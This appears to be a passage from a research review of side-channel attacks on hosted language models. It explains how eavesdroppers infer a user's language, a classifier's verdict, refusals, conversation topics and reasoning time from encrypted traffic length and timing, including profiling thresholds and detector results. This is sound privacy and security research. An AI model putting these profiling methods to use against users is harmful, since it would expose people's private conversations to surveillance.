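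The attacker also needs the true byte lengths of the text. Either measurement alone gave an average precision of about 70% on Tower, with bytes per token slightly ahead, and the two together gave 82.5%. Both use the output length, so a service that hides it prevents both. According to *NetEcho*, Cloudflare already pads all of its traffic with extra bytes, while OpenAI and others pad their web chatbot traffic but not their API traffic. Compression would also obscure the lengths. Arnett and colleagues found that a language with four times as many bytes as English has only about 1.7 times as many after compression with gzip, a common compression program.

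The attacker doesn't need to know what kind of text the victim translates. When Zhang and colleagues kept the FLORES profiles but had the victim translate proceedings of the European Parliament, precision on Tower fell only from 82.5% to 79.1%. Larger changes of subject may reduce precision more. Ovcharov found that with GPT-4o's tokenizer, Ukrainian took 15% more tokens per word in Wikipedia articles than in news. Part of that difference may be due to longer words, which would add bytes as well as tokens. Still, it is much larger than the average gap between Spanish and French in Ovcharov's measurements, which is 4%.

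The test included only 12 of the 100 languages M2M100 can translate into, which made the attacker's job easier. Adding Catalan, Romanian or Galician would make Spanish and Italian harder to identify. But an attacker who already suspects that the victim speaks either Russian or German would need fewer than 50 requests.

These tests did not include an attack on a commercial translation service. Zhang and colleagues tested three models and expected English-centred ones such as OpenAI's to leak more, because their tokenizers treated languages very unequally. This was true of GPT-4's tokenizer but is less true of OpenAI's current one.

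### Other tasks

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an eavesdropper could learn a user's language from the answers to any kind of request, not just translations, without needing the input length or the source language. They base this on the roughly 70% accuracy they got from bytes per token alone. They didn't test the attack beyond translation, and the 70% figure comes from ordinary prose, with 50 translations to average over.

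Chatbot answers are more mixed. An answer to a Korean programmer may be mostly code, which has the same number of bytes per token whatever language the programmer speaks. Many people also write their language in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues found that Hinglish, which is Hindi in Latin letters, often with English mixed in, took 1.36 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, compared with 4.78 times for Hindi in its own script. An eavesdropper would have trouble telling a Hinglish conversation from an English one, because much of the difference in bytes per token between languages comes from their scripts.

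Reasoning models cause a bigger problem for the attacker. Suppose the model generates 400 hidden reasoning tokens before the 45-token translation in the earlier example. The response now takes 8.9 seconds instead of 0.9, and the apparent rate falls from 200 bytes per second to 20. If the amount of reasoning changes from one request to the next, that variation will hide any difference between languages. The attacker can avoid this by timing from the first visible token if the service streams its answer, but if the answer arrives whole, there is no obvious way to separate reasoning time from the time spent generating the answer.

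The language of a chatbot conversation can leak, though the direct evidence for this comes from a more detailed signal than total length. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) had ChatGPT's website write 300 three-paragraph stories in each of ten popular languages. They trained a small neural network to identify the language from the size and timing of the encrypted packets, using only the first 400 packets of each response so that the network couldn't simply rely on the story's length. From a single story, the network was right 49% of the time with GPT-4 and 48% with GPT-4o, compared with 10% for random guessing. German, Russian and Chinese were the easiest to recognise.

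The experiment only partly supports Zhang and colleagues' suggestion. If packet sizes still reflected the number of bytes in each token, the network may have used the same difference between languages. But Carlini and Nasr write that services had already patched the leak of individual token lengths. The network also received the timing of the packets, which depends on optimisations such as speculative decoding, and the researchers did not report how much size and timing each contributed. An eavesdropper who sees only the total size and total time has much less information.

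Packet lengths can also reveal the language of encrypted internet phone calls, as Wright, Ballard and colleagues showed in *Language Identification of Encrypted VoIP Traffic* long before ChatGPT appeared. Those calls used a form of compression that uses more data for some sounds than for others, so packet length depended on what the callers were saying.

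## Can response length reveal a classification or a refusal?

Suppose an insurer's software asks a language model whether a claim looks fraudulent. If the model answers only "yes" or "no", both answers are about one token long, so their length doesn't reveal the verdict. But if the model also explains its verdict, and the explanations average 90 tokens for a "yes" and 60 for a "no", an eavesdropper who can estimate the length has a good chance of guessing the verdict.

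Developers have good reasons to ask for explanations, which can make a model's decisions more accurate and let people check them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Med-PaLM, a Google model that makes medical diagnoses and explains its reasoning.

### Drawing a line between "yes" and "no"

In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker knows what task the service performs and can use it like any other customer, but can't see the system prompt or the victim's text. The attacker first submits 200 inputs, 100 for each verdict, and records the input length, the verdict and the token count each time. The length of the input also affects the length of the answer, so the attacker fits a threshold that depends on it:

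threshold = α × input length in bytes + β

If α is 0.1 and β is 60 (invented values), the threshold is 80 tokens for a 200-byte input and 120 tokens for a 600-byte input. A 100-token answer would count as long for the first input and short for the second.

The attacker chooses α and β by looking at precision, the share of guesses that are right, for each verdict separately. A threshold that gets 90% of its "yes" guesses right and 50% of its "no" guesses has a respectable average of 70%, but its "no" guesses are worthless. To avoid such thresholds, the attacker maximises

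average of the two precisions − 0.5 × the difference between them

A threshold's score is the lower of its two precisions, so a threshold with precisions of 90% and 50% scores 50, while one with 72% and 68% scores 68. Once the attacker has chosen a threshold, they need only the input length and token count of a victim's request to attack it.

Zhang and colleagues tested each threshold on 200 new inputs, again 100 for each verdict. Their success rate is the average of the two precisions, so random guessing would score 50%.

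### Twelve classification tasks

The experiments used all 12 two-way classification tasks in Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks. In three of them, the model decides whether two arguments about the death penalty, gun control or gay marriage make the same point. In others, it decides whether a social media post is offensive, whether a summary matches a product review, or whether a sentence is a question. Few people would mind an eavesdropper learning these answers, but the same method would apply to more sensitive classifications, such as a medical diagnosis.

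Developers often put a few worked examples in the system prompt to show the model what they want. Zhang and colleagues did the same, with one to three examples for each verdict. They had GPT-4 Turbo write the explanations in these examples, each either one or three sentences long, so they could control whether one verdict had longer explanations.

The researchers first made all the example explanations equally long. With three examples per verdict and exact token counts, the attack on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 succeeded 63.1% of the time when the examples were short and 66.7% when they were long. On some tasks it succeeded more than 75% of the time. The model therefore has a length bias that doesn't come from the examples. In the death penalty task, for instance, it wrote more when it judged two arguments to be different than when it judged them to be the same.

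This natural leak is fairly weak. If the lengths were normally distributed, a success rate of 63% to 67% would correspond to a separation of about 0.7 to 0.9, a little less than in the loan example.

### The effect of hidden examples

The leak grew when the examples had the same bias as the model, with three sentences for the verdict it already explained at greater length and one for the other. It shrank when the examples had the opposite bias:

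| Examples in the system prompt | Average success on Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|
| One sentence for both verdicts | 63.1% |
| Three sentences for both verdicts | 66.7% |
| Lengths that reinforce the model's bias | 79.2% |
| Lengths that oppose the model's bias | 55% |

Zhang and colleagues put the average gain from reinforcing examples at about 15%. Most of the gain came from the first two examples per verdict. Success was 72.9% with one example, 78.1% with two and 79.2% with three.

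A developer can therefore make the leak much larger without meaning to. They might naturally write a one-sentence example answer for an approved loan and a three-sentence one for a rejected loan, since a rejected applicant will want to know why. The attacker doesn't have to see these examples, because the profiling requests go through the same system prompt and the answers have the same bias in length. If the developer changes the examples, though, the attacker may have to profile the service again.

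Opposing examples brought the attack's average success rate close to chance, but they are hard to get right. On some tasks they only weakened the bias, and on others they reversed it. An attacker can exploit a reversed bias just as well. On one task the attack still succeeded 75% of the time.

Some applications choose new examples for each request by searching a database. Zhang and colleagues expect a similar leak if the explanations in the database are longer for one verdict than for another, but they didn't test this.

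### Results on other models

The researchers repeated the attack with reinforcing examples on seven models, using five of the twelve tasks. Average success ranged from 72.3% on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to 93.1% on GPT-4o mini, with 86.9% on the larger GPT-4o. The attack succeeded most often when the task was deciding whether a sentence is a question, reaching 97.7% on GPT-4o mini. Leakage did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Gemma 2 family, the middle of the three sizes leaked the most.

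GPT-4o averaged about 88.5% over all twelve tasks, so the choice of five does not explain its high figure. The reinforcing examples probably explain part of it. These results show how large the leak can get, and it would probably be smaller for a developer who happened to write balanced examples.

Randomness in the model's writing did little to hide the verdict. Most of the experiments set temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero to make answers as repeatable as possible. At 0.7, average success fell from 82.9% to 80.8% on Gemma 2 and rose from 86.9% to 87.8% on GPT-4o.

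With Gemma 2, the attack failed on one task, which was to decide whether a comment is "hope speech" (encouraging and about equality, diversity or inclusion). The model's explanations were about equally long for both verdicts, and biased examples mainly made a few of them extremely long, which distorted the length threshold used to separate the verdicts. With reinforcing examples, the attack succeeded 43.5% of the time, worse than guessing. On GPT-4o, it succeeded about 82% of the time on the same task. A developer therefore can't tell from the task alone whether a service is safe, and has to measure the lengths on the model in use.

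The attacker learns the model's classification, which may be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the inputs that the model had classified correctly, the attack's success rate rose by about one percentage point, so the attacker could infer the model's wrong classifications nearly as easily as its correct ones.

### Using response time instead of token count

When the attacker used response times from a local machine instead of exact counts, average success on Gemma 2 fell by only 3.5 points, to 75.8%. About half of the total loss came from the offensive-post task, where success fell by 21.7 points. The two classes in that task were very unequal in size, and the attacker's scoring rule set a threshold that balanced precision across them but lowered overall success.

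Against GPT-4o over the internet, with live probes to track the server's speed, the attack succeeded 74.7% of the time. That is about 12 points lower than with exact token counts on the five tasks, but surprisingly high given how weakly the service's response times correlated with token count. The reinforcing examples help explain this, because they had moved the average lengths for the two verdicts far enough apart to tell them apart despite a lot of noise.

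The drop from 86.9% to 74.7% corresponds to a drop in separation from about 2.2 to 1.3. If timing noise reduced the separation on Gemma 2 in the same proportion, success with balanced examples would fall from 67% to about 60%. This is only a rough guide, because it applies one service's noise to another model's lengths.

### One measurement per verdict

A verdict usually belongs to a single request, so the eavesdropper can't combine 50 of them as in the translation attack.

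Averaging response lengths can still reveal how often a service reaches each verdict. In the loan example, rejections average 120 tokens and approvals 100. If an eavesdropper on the lender's connection sees 1,000 decisions that average 104 tokens, it can infer that about 20% were rejections, give or take three or four percentage points. A competitor might want that figure even if it can't tell who was rejected.

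Profiling may also be harder than in the experiment. Anyone can send 200 questions to a public chatbot, but submitting 200 made-up loan applications would probably attract attention. An attacker who can't profile the service could build a copy of it, but wouldn't know which examples to put in the system prompt.

### Refusals

When a chatbot receives a request that might be harmful, it decides whether to help or refuse. A helpful answer may run to several paragraphs, while the traditional refusal is a single sentence. An eavesdropper who recognises a refusal from its length learns that the user asked for something the model treated as forbidden. The user may have done nothing wrong, since models also refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

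Song and colleagues tested this from a neighbouring GPU, using delays in shared memory to time each answer. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model finished it quickly enough.

The attack worked best on the smallest model, the half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with a balanced accuracy of 0.955. The attacker got 42 of 44 prompts right in a single run. With so few prompts, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.85. On the 14-billion-parameter version, balanced accuracy was 0.65 in one run and 0.82 in another, and in a third run the attacker couldn't tell where one answer ended and the next began.

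The attack also failed on two other models. Mistral-7B refused only 2 of the 22 prompts it was supposed to refuse and answered the rest at full length, so there were few short refusals to detect. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals were short and took 90 to 120 seconds less than its answers, but in two of three runs the attacker couldn't separate the requests properly. In the third run, the requests separated cleanly and the attacker still did no better than chance, which is odd given such a large time difference.

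An eavesdropper on the network would not have had the same trouble with Llama. Network traffic shows when each request begins and when its answer arrives, so a 90-second difference would be easy to detect. Song and colleagues' results therefore reflect the difficulty of watching from another GPU more than how well length hides a refusal.

### Do current models still refuse briefly?

All the models in that test date from 2024, and refusals have changed since then. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by style. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and 72% of those were identical. An eavesdropper could recognise a stock sentence like this from its exact size alone, unless the service pads its messages.

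Newer models usually give a reason, and many go on to offer something else, such as safety information or steps for a legitimate version of the task:

| Model | Refusals that give no reason | Refusals that include alternative content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 44% |

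These figures are only a proxy for length, because Li and colleagues did not count tokens. A refusal with no stated reason can still be long if it lists helplines, and a stated reason can be only a few words. But a refusal that contains alternative content is almost certainly longer than GPT-4o's stock sentence.

Other comparisons mostly agree. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found far fewer stock refusals in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 than in Sonnet 3.5, though a newer Qwen model gave more than its predecessor. Refusal style can also depend on the subject. According to *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's models often refused requests involving chemical risks with a single sentence, while Claude models tended to include some explanation.

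One cause is a change in training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety rules allow. Earlier models learned to either comply or refuse. For GPT-5, each practice answer to a safety-related request received a score:

score = helpfulness × safety

Both factors run from 0 to 1. A one-line refusal is perfectly safe but not very helpful, so its score is low. A longer refusal that explains the problem and suggests a safe alternative is just as safe but more helpful, so it scores higher. The training therefore tends to reward longer refusals.

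Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about igniting fireworks material electrically. OpenAI's older o3 model answered a neutrally worded version in full, with calculations and a list of parts. When they asked for the same information more bluntly, it refused in eight words. An eavesdropper could easily have told the two replies apart by size. GPT-5 declined to give the details even for the neutral version, but its reply was about 160 words long, mostly advice on standards and certified equipment, so by length alone it looks like an ordinary short answer.

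GPT-5 can give general guidance and leave out the dangerous details, which is neither a refusal nor full compliance. Such partial answers make it less clear what an observer would be trying to detect. GPT-5 still refuses requests with clearly harmful intent, giving a brief reason and, where possible, alternatives.

### How much longer refusals help

Longer refusals are still often shorter than ordinary answers. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) measured 998 refusals and found lengths of 6 to 95 words, or very roughly 8 to 125 tokens. Models trained to give a fixed refusal wrote much shorter refusals than models trained with the paper's proposed method. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to follow written principles, gives refusals with explanations and alternatives as its most extreme example of answers that have to be longer.

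Even a moderate increase in the length of refusals can make them much harder to pick out, because most requests are harmless. Suppose the lengths of a chatbot's ordinary answers are normally distributed, with a mean of 400 tokens and a standard deviation of 150, and the chatbot refuses one request in a hundred. Suppose also that all refusals have the same length, and an eavesdropper flags every answer of that length or shorter. If refusals are 10 tokens long, about two in three flagged answers are refusals. If they are 200 tokens long, only about one in ten is. These figures are invented, and real conversations contain more very short answers than a normal distribution predicts. A reply to "thanks" may be as short as any refusal, although the size of the user's message would help an eavesdropper tell them apart.

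The length of a refusal may reveal something about the request. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for offensive content about 41 groups, changing only the name of the group. Even when a model refused a prompt for every group, the length of the refusal varied greatly between groups. No one has tested whether an eavesdropper could infer the group from the length, and it would probably be difficult to do so from a single refusal.

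Refusals are harder to detect from generation time when a model reasons before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) shows in four open models that this reasoning affects whether the model refuses. In the fireworks example, o3 reasoned about OpenAI's rules before it wrote its eight-word refusal. An observer who can measure only the total generation time, like Song and colleagues' attacker, could mistake such a refusal for an ordinary answer. A network eavesdropper would see a pause followed by a very small message, which is a useful clue, but a hard sum with a one-line answer would produce the same pattern.

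Some of the shortest refusals now come from filters that stop a request before the model writes anything. In Li and colleagues' test, providers blocked 9.5% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro and to xAI's Grok 4.20, and 3% of those to Claude Opus 4.6, without returning any text from the model. Such a block takes no generation time and should be easy to tell from a full answer, however long the model's own refusals have become.

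## Can timing reveal the topic or type of task?

An eavesdropper who knows only how long an answer took can learn little about its subject. A 300-token answer about tax law takes about as long as a 300-token answer about back pain. The type of task is easier to guess from the total time, because a summary is usually shorter than a computer program. But if the service streams its answers, the eavesdropper can also record the size and arrival time of every packet and learn far more from them.

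### What the packet record adds

If a 300-token answer arrives over six seconds, one token per packet, the full record contains 300 packet sizes and 299 intervals between packets. The sizes show roughly where the long words are, and the intervals show where the model sped up or slowed down. The total duration is a single number, the sum of the intervals, so it can't contain any information that the full record lacks.

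The timing pattern can identify a topic even when length can't. Carlini and Nasr had simulated users ask open models for either medical advice or help with coding. Using only the intervals between packets, their classifier told the two apart 89.5% to 99.8% of the time after ten messages, depending on the method the server used to speed up generation. On ChatGPT's website they used packet sizes as well, with the same 400-packet limit as in their language test. From one answer, the classifier was right 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, compared with 50% for random guessing.

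Timing depends on the topic because methods such as speculative decoding generate predictable text faster. Carlini and Nasr timed the first 100 tokens of easy answers, such as counting from 1 to 100, and of hard ones, such as a program that checks for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took equally long for both. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on the easy ones.

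Timing and packet size can also be much more useful together than apart. With Claude 3 Opus, Carlini and Nasr at first tried to tell two known prompts apart by timing and were right only 60% of the time, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. When they used packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet held, they were right every time.

These profiles can go out of date. An attack on GPT-3.5 worked well for about a month and then suddenly did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

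### Six types of task

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured how much each part of the packet record contributes. They used 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: summarisation, code (such as "Implement binary search in Python"), mathematics, logic, technical explanation and adversarial requests, which try to make a model misbehave. They sent each prompt to ten open models, in 100 separate sessions per model, and collected 60,000 answers.

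For each model, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 48 of the prompts and tested it on the other 12. They repeated this five times, holding back different prompts each time. Testing on unseen prompts matters because a classifier trained on 99 answers to a prompt might just recognise the hundredth.

| Information available to the classifier | Correct category, average over ten models |
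|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 16.7% |
| Total volume of the response | 37.1% |
| Packet sizes in the response | 49.1% |
| Timing of the response | 55.4% |
| All response features | 67.4% |
| Request only | 51.7% |
| Request and response | 65.1% |

Predictions based on total volume, the closest measure here to token count, were right more than twice as often as guessing, so the length of an answer carries some information about the type of task. The researchers did not test duration by itself. Their timing figure comes from eight features, including the average interval between packets, so it overstates what an observer could infer from only the start and end times of an answer.

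An eavesdropper with the full record gains little from the total volume. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed volume from the response features, accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points. Removing packet sizes lowered it by 8.3 points, and removing timing lowered it by 7.3.

The size of the request also gave information about the task, because a summarisation prompt contains the text to be summarised. The median encrypted request was 1,388 bytes for summarisation and 77.5 bytes for mathematics. Pouryousef and colleagues concentrate on the response because users can make a prompt longer or shorter without changing the task. A real eavesdropper would normally see both the request and the response, but in this experiment using both worked slightly less well than using the response alone. The classifier had only 48 prompts to learn from, so it may have relied too heavily on chance patterns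 in their lengths.

The paper's abstract gives a higher mean accuracy for the same attack, 76.7%, but no experiment in the results section produces that number. The abstract also gives 90.7% for a related attack on teams of agents, while the best result in the body is 86.0%. The number of agent runs differs too, with 2,838 in the abstract and 3,970 in the body. The abstract probably describes an earlier version of the work. The 67.4% is the better figure to use because the paper explains how the researchers obtained it.

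Even that average hides large differences between models, with a standard deviation of about 11 points.

### Why the classifier confused code with mathematics

Summaries were the easiest category to recognise, at 79.9%, and code was the hardest, at 52.8%. The classifier mistook 16.2% of the code answers for mathematics and 15.1% of the mathematics answers for code. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that both often consist of several similar steps. Code and mathematics also had the closest average intervals between packets of all fifteen pairs of categories.

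Answers in the two categories differed substantially in length and duration, so it is a little surprising that the classifier couldn't use this to tell the categories apart. Length probably varies too much within each category; for example, a three-line function and a long program are both code. The classifier also had only about eight code prompts to learn from.

### A small test on a quiet server

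The experiment is smaller than its 60,000 answers suggest. Sending a prompt 100 times shows how consistently a model answers it, but reveals little about the variety of things people ask. Ten prompts can't represent all requests for code, and many real requests fit several of the six categories or none of them. For example, someone might ask for a program and an explanation of the mathematics behind it.

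The models were also small, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the researchers' own server, which sent each piece of text in a separate message. A commercial service has many customers competing for the same machines, and may group tokens or pad its messages. Pouryousef and colleagues also assume that the eavesdropper can tell where each conversation starts and ends.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each model, so the eavesdropper needs to know which model the victim is using. Another classifier identified the right model out of ten 95.7% of the time from the packet record. Its accuracy was only 23.1% from the total volume of the response, so here too the pattern revealed far more than the total.

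### Agents leave a longer record

An agent calls a model repeatedly, and may run programs or search the web between calls. Each call adds traffic, so an eavesdropper has more data to analyze than from a single question and answer.

Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten types of task, including bargaining, fixing bugs, medical reasoning and contract analysis. To see how much the workflow alone would reveal, they removed every feature based on packet sizes or amounts of data, leaving only timing, pauses, direction and the order of events. The classifier still identified the task 54.0% of the time when all the agents talked to one another and 58.7% when a central planner coordinated them, compared with 10% for random guessing.

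With sizes and amounts included, the figures rose to 85.3% and 86.0%. The most useful feature was the amount of data the agents sent to the model in a burst. An agent often includes earlier results in its next request, so the requests may reveal as much about the work as the answers do.

A single agent's traffic was enough to identify the team's task 66.5% of the time without a planner and 78.0% with one. But a classifier trained on one arrangement and tested on the other was right only 52% of the time, compared with 83% when both were the same. An eavesdropper would therefore get the best results by profiling teams organised like the victim's. All the agents ran the same 3-billion-parameter model, so the test doesn't show how well a profile would work on another model.

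Agents that use the real web are harder to classify. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 runs of agents doing 20 tasks, grouped into five scenarios such as general question answering and writing software or analysing data. They tried 13 existing methods for analysing encrypted traffic. The best identified the right scenario 72.7% of the time, and the worst 43.1%.

The methods most often confused general question answering with assessing scientific evidence. In both, the agent searches for information, draws a conclusion and writes an answer. Li and colleagues also retrained eight of the methods using only the traffic between the agent and the model. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, so including the web traffic had made these methods less accurate on average. The web traffic still contained some useful information, since accuracy ranged from 39% to 63% without the model's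 traffic.

### Picking out one sensitive topic

A government or an employer may only want to know who is asking about one forbidden subject, not the topic of every conversation. McDonald and Bar Or tested this kind of detection in *Whisper Leak* by trying to pick out questions about whether money laundering is legal.

The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, ranging from "Is money laundering illegal?" to questions about international law. They sent each one 100 times to 28 commercially hosted models. For background traffic, they used 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They held back a fifth of the money laundering questions for testing, so the detector had to recognise wordings it hadn't seen.

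The researchers trained three kinds of detector: LightGBM, which combines many decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order; and a version of BERT, a small language model, which received the packet sizes and intervals as if they were words. They trained each kind on sizes only, on intervals only, and on both.

The scores depend on recall, the share of the target conversations that the detector flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. A stricter detector usually has higher precision and lower recall. McDonald and Bar Or used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50% on this test.

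With intervals only, a typical score was about 70% for all three detectors. With sizes only, it was 93% to 97%. These are the best scores that any of the three detectors achieved on some of the models:

| Model and host | Intervals only | Sizes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 64.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft | 61.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 76.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
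| GPT-4.1 nano, Microsoft | 85.4% | 91.0% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 80.0% | 80.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 83.4% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 67.7% | 70.5% | 71.2% |

Across all 28 models, 13 had a best score of 98% or more, though the paper's text puts the number at 17.

Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 sent about one token per message, so the message sizes revealed the length of almost every token, and the intervals between messages added no further information. Weiss and colleagues used the same leak to reconstruct whole sentences. Claude 3 Haiku sent about six tokens per message and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 18, which hid the lengths of individual tokens. For these two models, the intervals were about as informative as the sizes, or more informative.

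The "intervals only" data include the whole sequence of intervals, which also shows how many messages the service sent. An eavesdropper who knew only the total duration would have much less information, and McDonald and Bar Or did not test that case. Their results are strong evidence that streamed traffic reveals a topic, but provide little evidence about whether the total response time would.

The task was also easier than recognising a broad subject. The 100 target questions all have much the same meaning, so their answers are probably similar. The detector may have learned to recognise one kind of answer rather than the subject of money laundering in general. Randomly chosen Quora questions include few on closely related subjects, such as whether tax evasion is illegal. A detector for political dissent would have to cover far more varied conversations and distinguish them from ordinary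 political ones.

An eavesdropper could, however, improve a detector by collecting more data. McDonald and Bar Or gathered about 121,000 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, and all three detectors improved as they trained on more of these conversations. The researchers collected their main results before OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI introduced protections such as padding, so the scores describe those services as they were in 2025.

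### When the topic is rare

False alarms already outnumbered real ones when one loan application in a hundred was rejected, and a sensitive topic may be much rarer than that. Imagine that an internet provider monitors a million conversations, of which one in 10,000, or 100 in all, are about the target topic. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- correct alarms: 90% of 100 = 90
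- false alarms: 1% of 999,900 = about 9,999
- share of alarms that are correct: 90 ÷ 10,089 = about 0.9%

More than 99 of every 100 people the provider investigated would have been talking about something else. For even half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only about one unrelated conversation in 11,000.

Li and colleagues tested detectors for agents being used in cyberattacks, using 20 attack runs and 189 harmless ones. One detector, Deep Fingerprinting, was first developed to recognise websites. It caught 17 of the 20 attacks and wrongly flagged 2 of the 189 harmless runs, so 17 of its 19 alarms were correct. If only one run in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rates would make about 0.8% of its alarms correct.

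Their results also show that accuracy alone can be misleading. All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 90.4% accurate on the same test. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the attacks. Several methods recognised attacks on websites, which produce distinctive traffic, but missed every request to write malicious code, which looks like ordinary programming to an outside observer.

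### How Whisper Leak avoids false alarms

McDonald and Bar Or estimated how their detectors would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, estimated precision was still 100% at a recall of 20%. At that recall, the detector flagged only the highest-scoring conversations, and no unrelated conversation in the test scored high enough to be flagged.

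The price is that the detector misses four out of five target conversations. In the provider's million conversations, it would find 20 of the 100, where the imaginary detector found 90. At a recall of 5%, which 20 of the models allowed without a false alarm, it would find five. Trying to catch more brings the false alarms back for most models:

| Model and host | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
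|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Groq | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o, Microsoft | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Only eight models kept a precision of 100% at 50% recall.

A government may be satisfied with finding a fifth of the people it is looking for if it never has to investigate anyone else. But the 100% figures are much less certain than they look, because McDonald and Bar Or projected them from a smaller test rather than observing 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target. They warn that the limited amount and variety of their data restricts how far the projection can be trusted.

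The test behind the table was small. If the detector saw about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions, a single false alarm would produce the 10.5% precision reported at 50% recall. At 20% recall, one false alarm in a test of that size would have reduced the projected precision from 100% to 4.5%. Even with no false alarms among 2,340 conversations, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.13%, which would put the precision at about 1.5%. The real precision may be far better, but finding out would require a test with many more unrelated conversations.

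Low recall also protects people less if they return to the same topic. If the detector has a 20% chance of catching each conversation, independently of the others, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one of a person's ten conversations on the topic. The true figure is probably lower, because someone whose phrasing escapes the detector once may phrase later questions similarly. Repeated alarms about the same person would also help an eavesdropper tell real targets from false ones, provided the false alarms don't keep falling on the same people.

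## What does thinking time reveal, and do dynamic budgets reveal more?

Reasoning models usually think longer about harder requests, so an eavesdropper who times the thinking can guess how hard a request was. No one seems to have published a test of this against a hosted service using thinking time alone. McDonald and Bar Or came closest, since the 28 hosted models they tested included some reasoning models, but they didn't test the pause before the answer by itself.

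The evidence is therefore indirect. AI companies document how their models decide how long to think, and researchers studying other questions have measured how the amount of reasoning depends on the request.

### The silence before the answer

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes the usage record of a request to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model used 2,624 reasoning tokens to solve a problem about a ship, then gave a 326-token answer. At 50 tokens a second, the user would wait about 52 seconds for the first word and less than seven more for the rest of the answer.

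An eavesdropper sees this wait as a pause in network traffic. If the service sends the answer all at once, the pause also includes the time spent writing it, but here that adds little.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, Claude 5 and later models leave the thinking text out of the reply unless the developer asks for it, so by default nothing readable arrives during the silence. The reply then contains only the answer and the encrypted copy of the reasoning that Green described, which arrives in one piece. An eavesdropper between the application and Anthropic could check the length of the silence against the size of that copy, but one between the user and the application sees only what the application passes on.

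Developers can fill the silence in three ways, and each changes what an eavesdropper can measure:

- **Summaries.** Anthropic and OpenAI will return a summary of the reasoning if the developer asks for one. At Anthropic, a second model writes it, and it can stream while the first model is still thinking. The first visible token then arrives early, and the eavesdropper has to work out where the summary ends and the answer begins. The length of the summary is a poor substitute for the length of the reasoning. Google, which also offers summaries, notes that its limits on thinking apply to the raw thoughts and not to the summaries.
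- **Preambles.** OpenAI suggests that developers who want a faster first token ask the model for a short preamble before it continues reasoning. This moves most of the silence to just after the preamble.
- **Progress updates.** Some Claude models write short messages between uses of a tool, such as a program that edits files. Anthropic tells developers to expect a pause of several seconds before such a message.

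None of these shortens the reasoning, so the total response time still includes it. An eavesdropper who sees one packet, a gap of 40 seconds and then a steady stream can easily guess that the model was reasoning during the gap.

In an agent, the model can think again after each tool result. If the tool runs on the customer's computer, each result goes back to the provider in a new request, so the eavesdropper can time the thinking at each step separately. A long silence midway through a job might mean that a tool returned something unexpected.

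### Who decides how long the model thinks

The oldest control is a token budget. In an example from Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the developer allows 10,000 tokens for a question about prime numbers. Google Cloud describes the budget on Gemini 2.5 and earlier models as an upper limit. If the developer doesn't set one, the model decides how much to think, up to 8,192 tokens. A "fixed" budget is therefore a maximum, and the model can still answer an easy question using far fewer tokens.

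Thinking budgets are going out of use. Claude 5 and later models reject requests that include one, and Gemini 3 models use named levels instead. Google Cloud describes the lowest level, "minimal", as close to a budget of zero.

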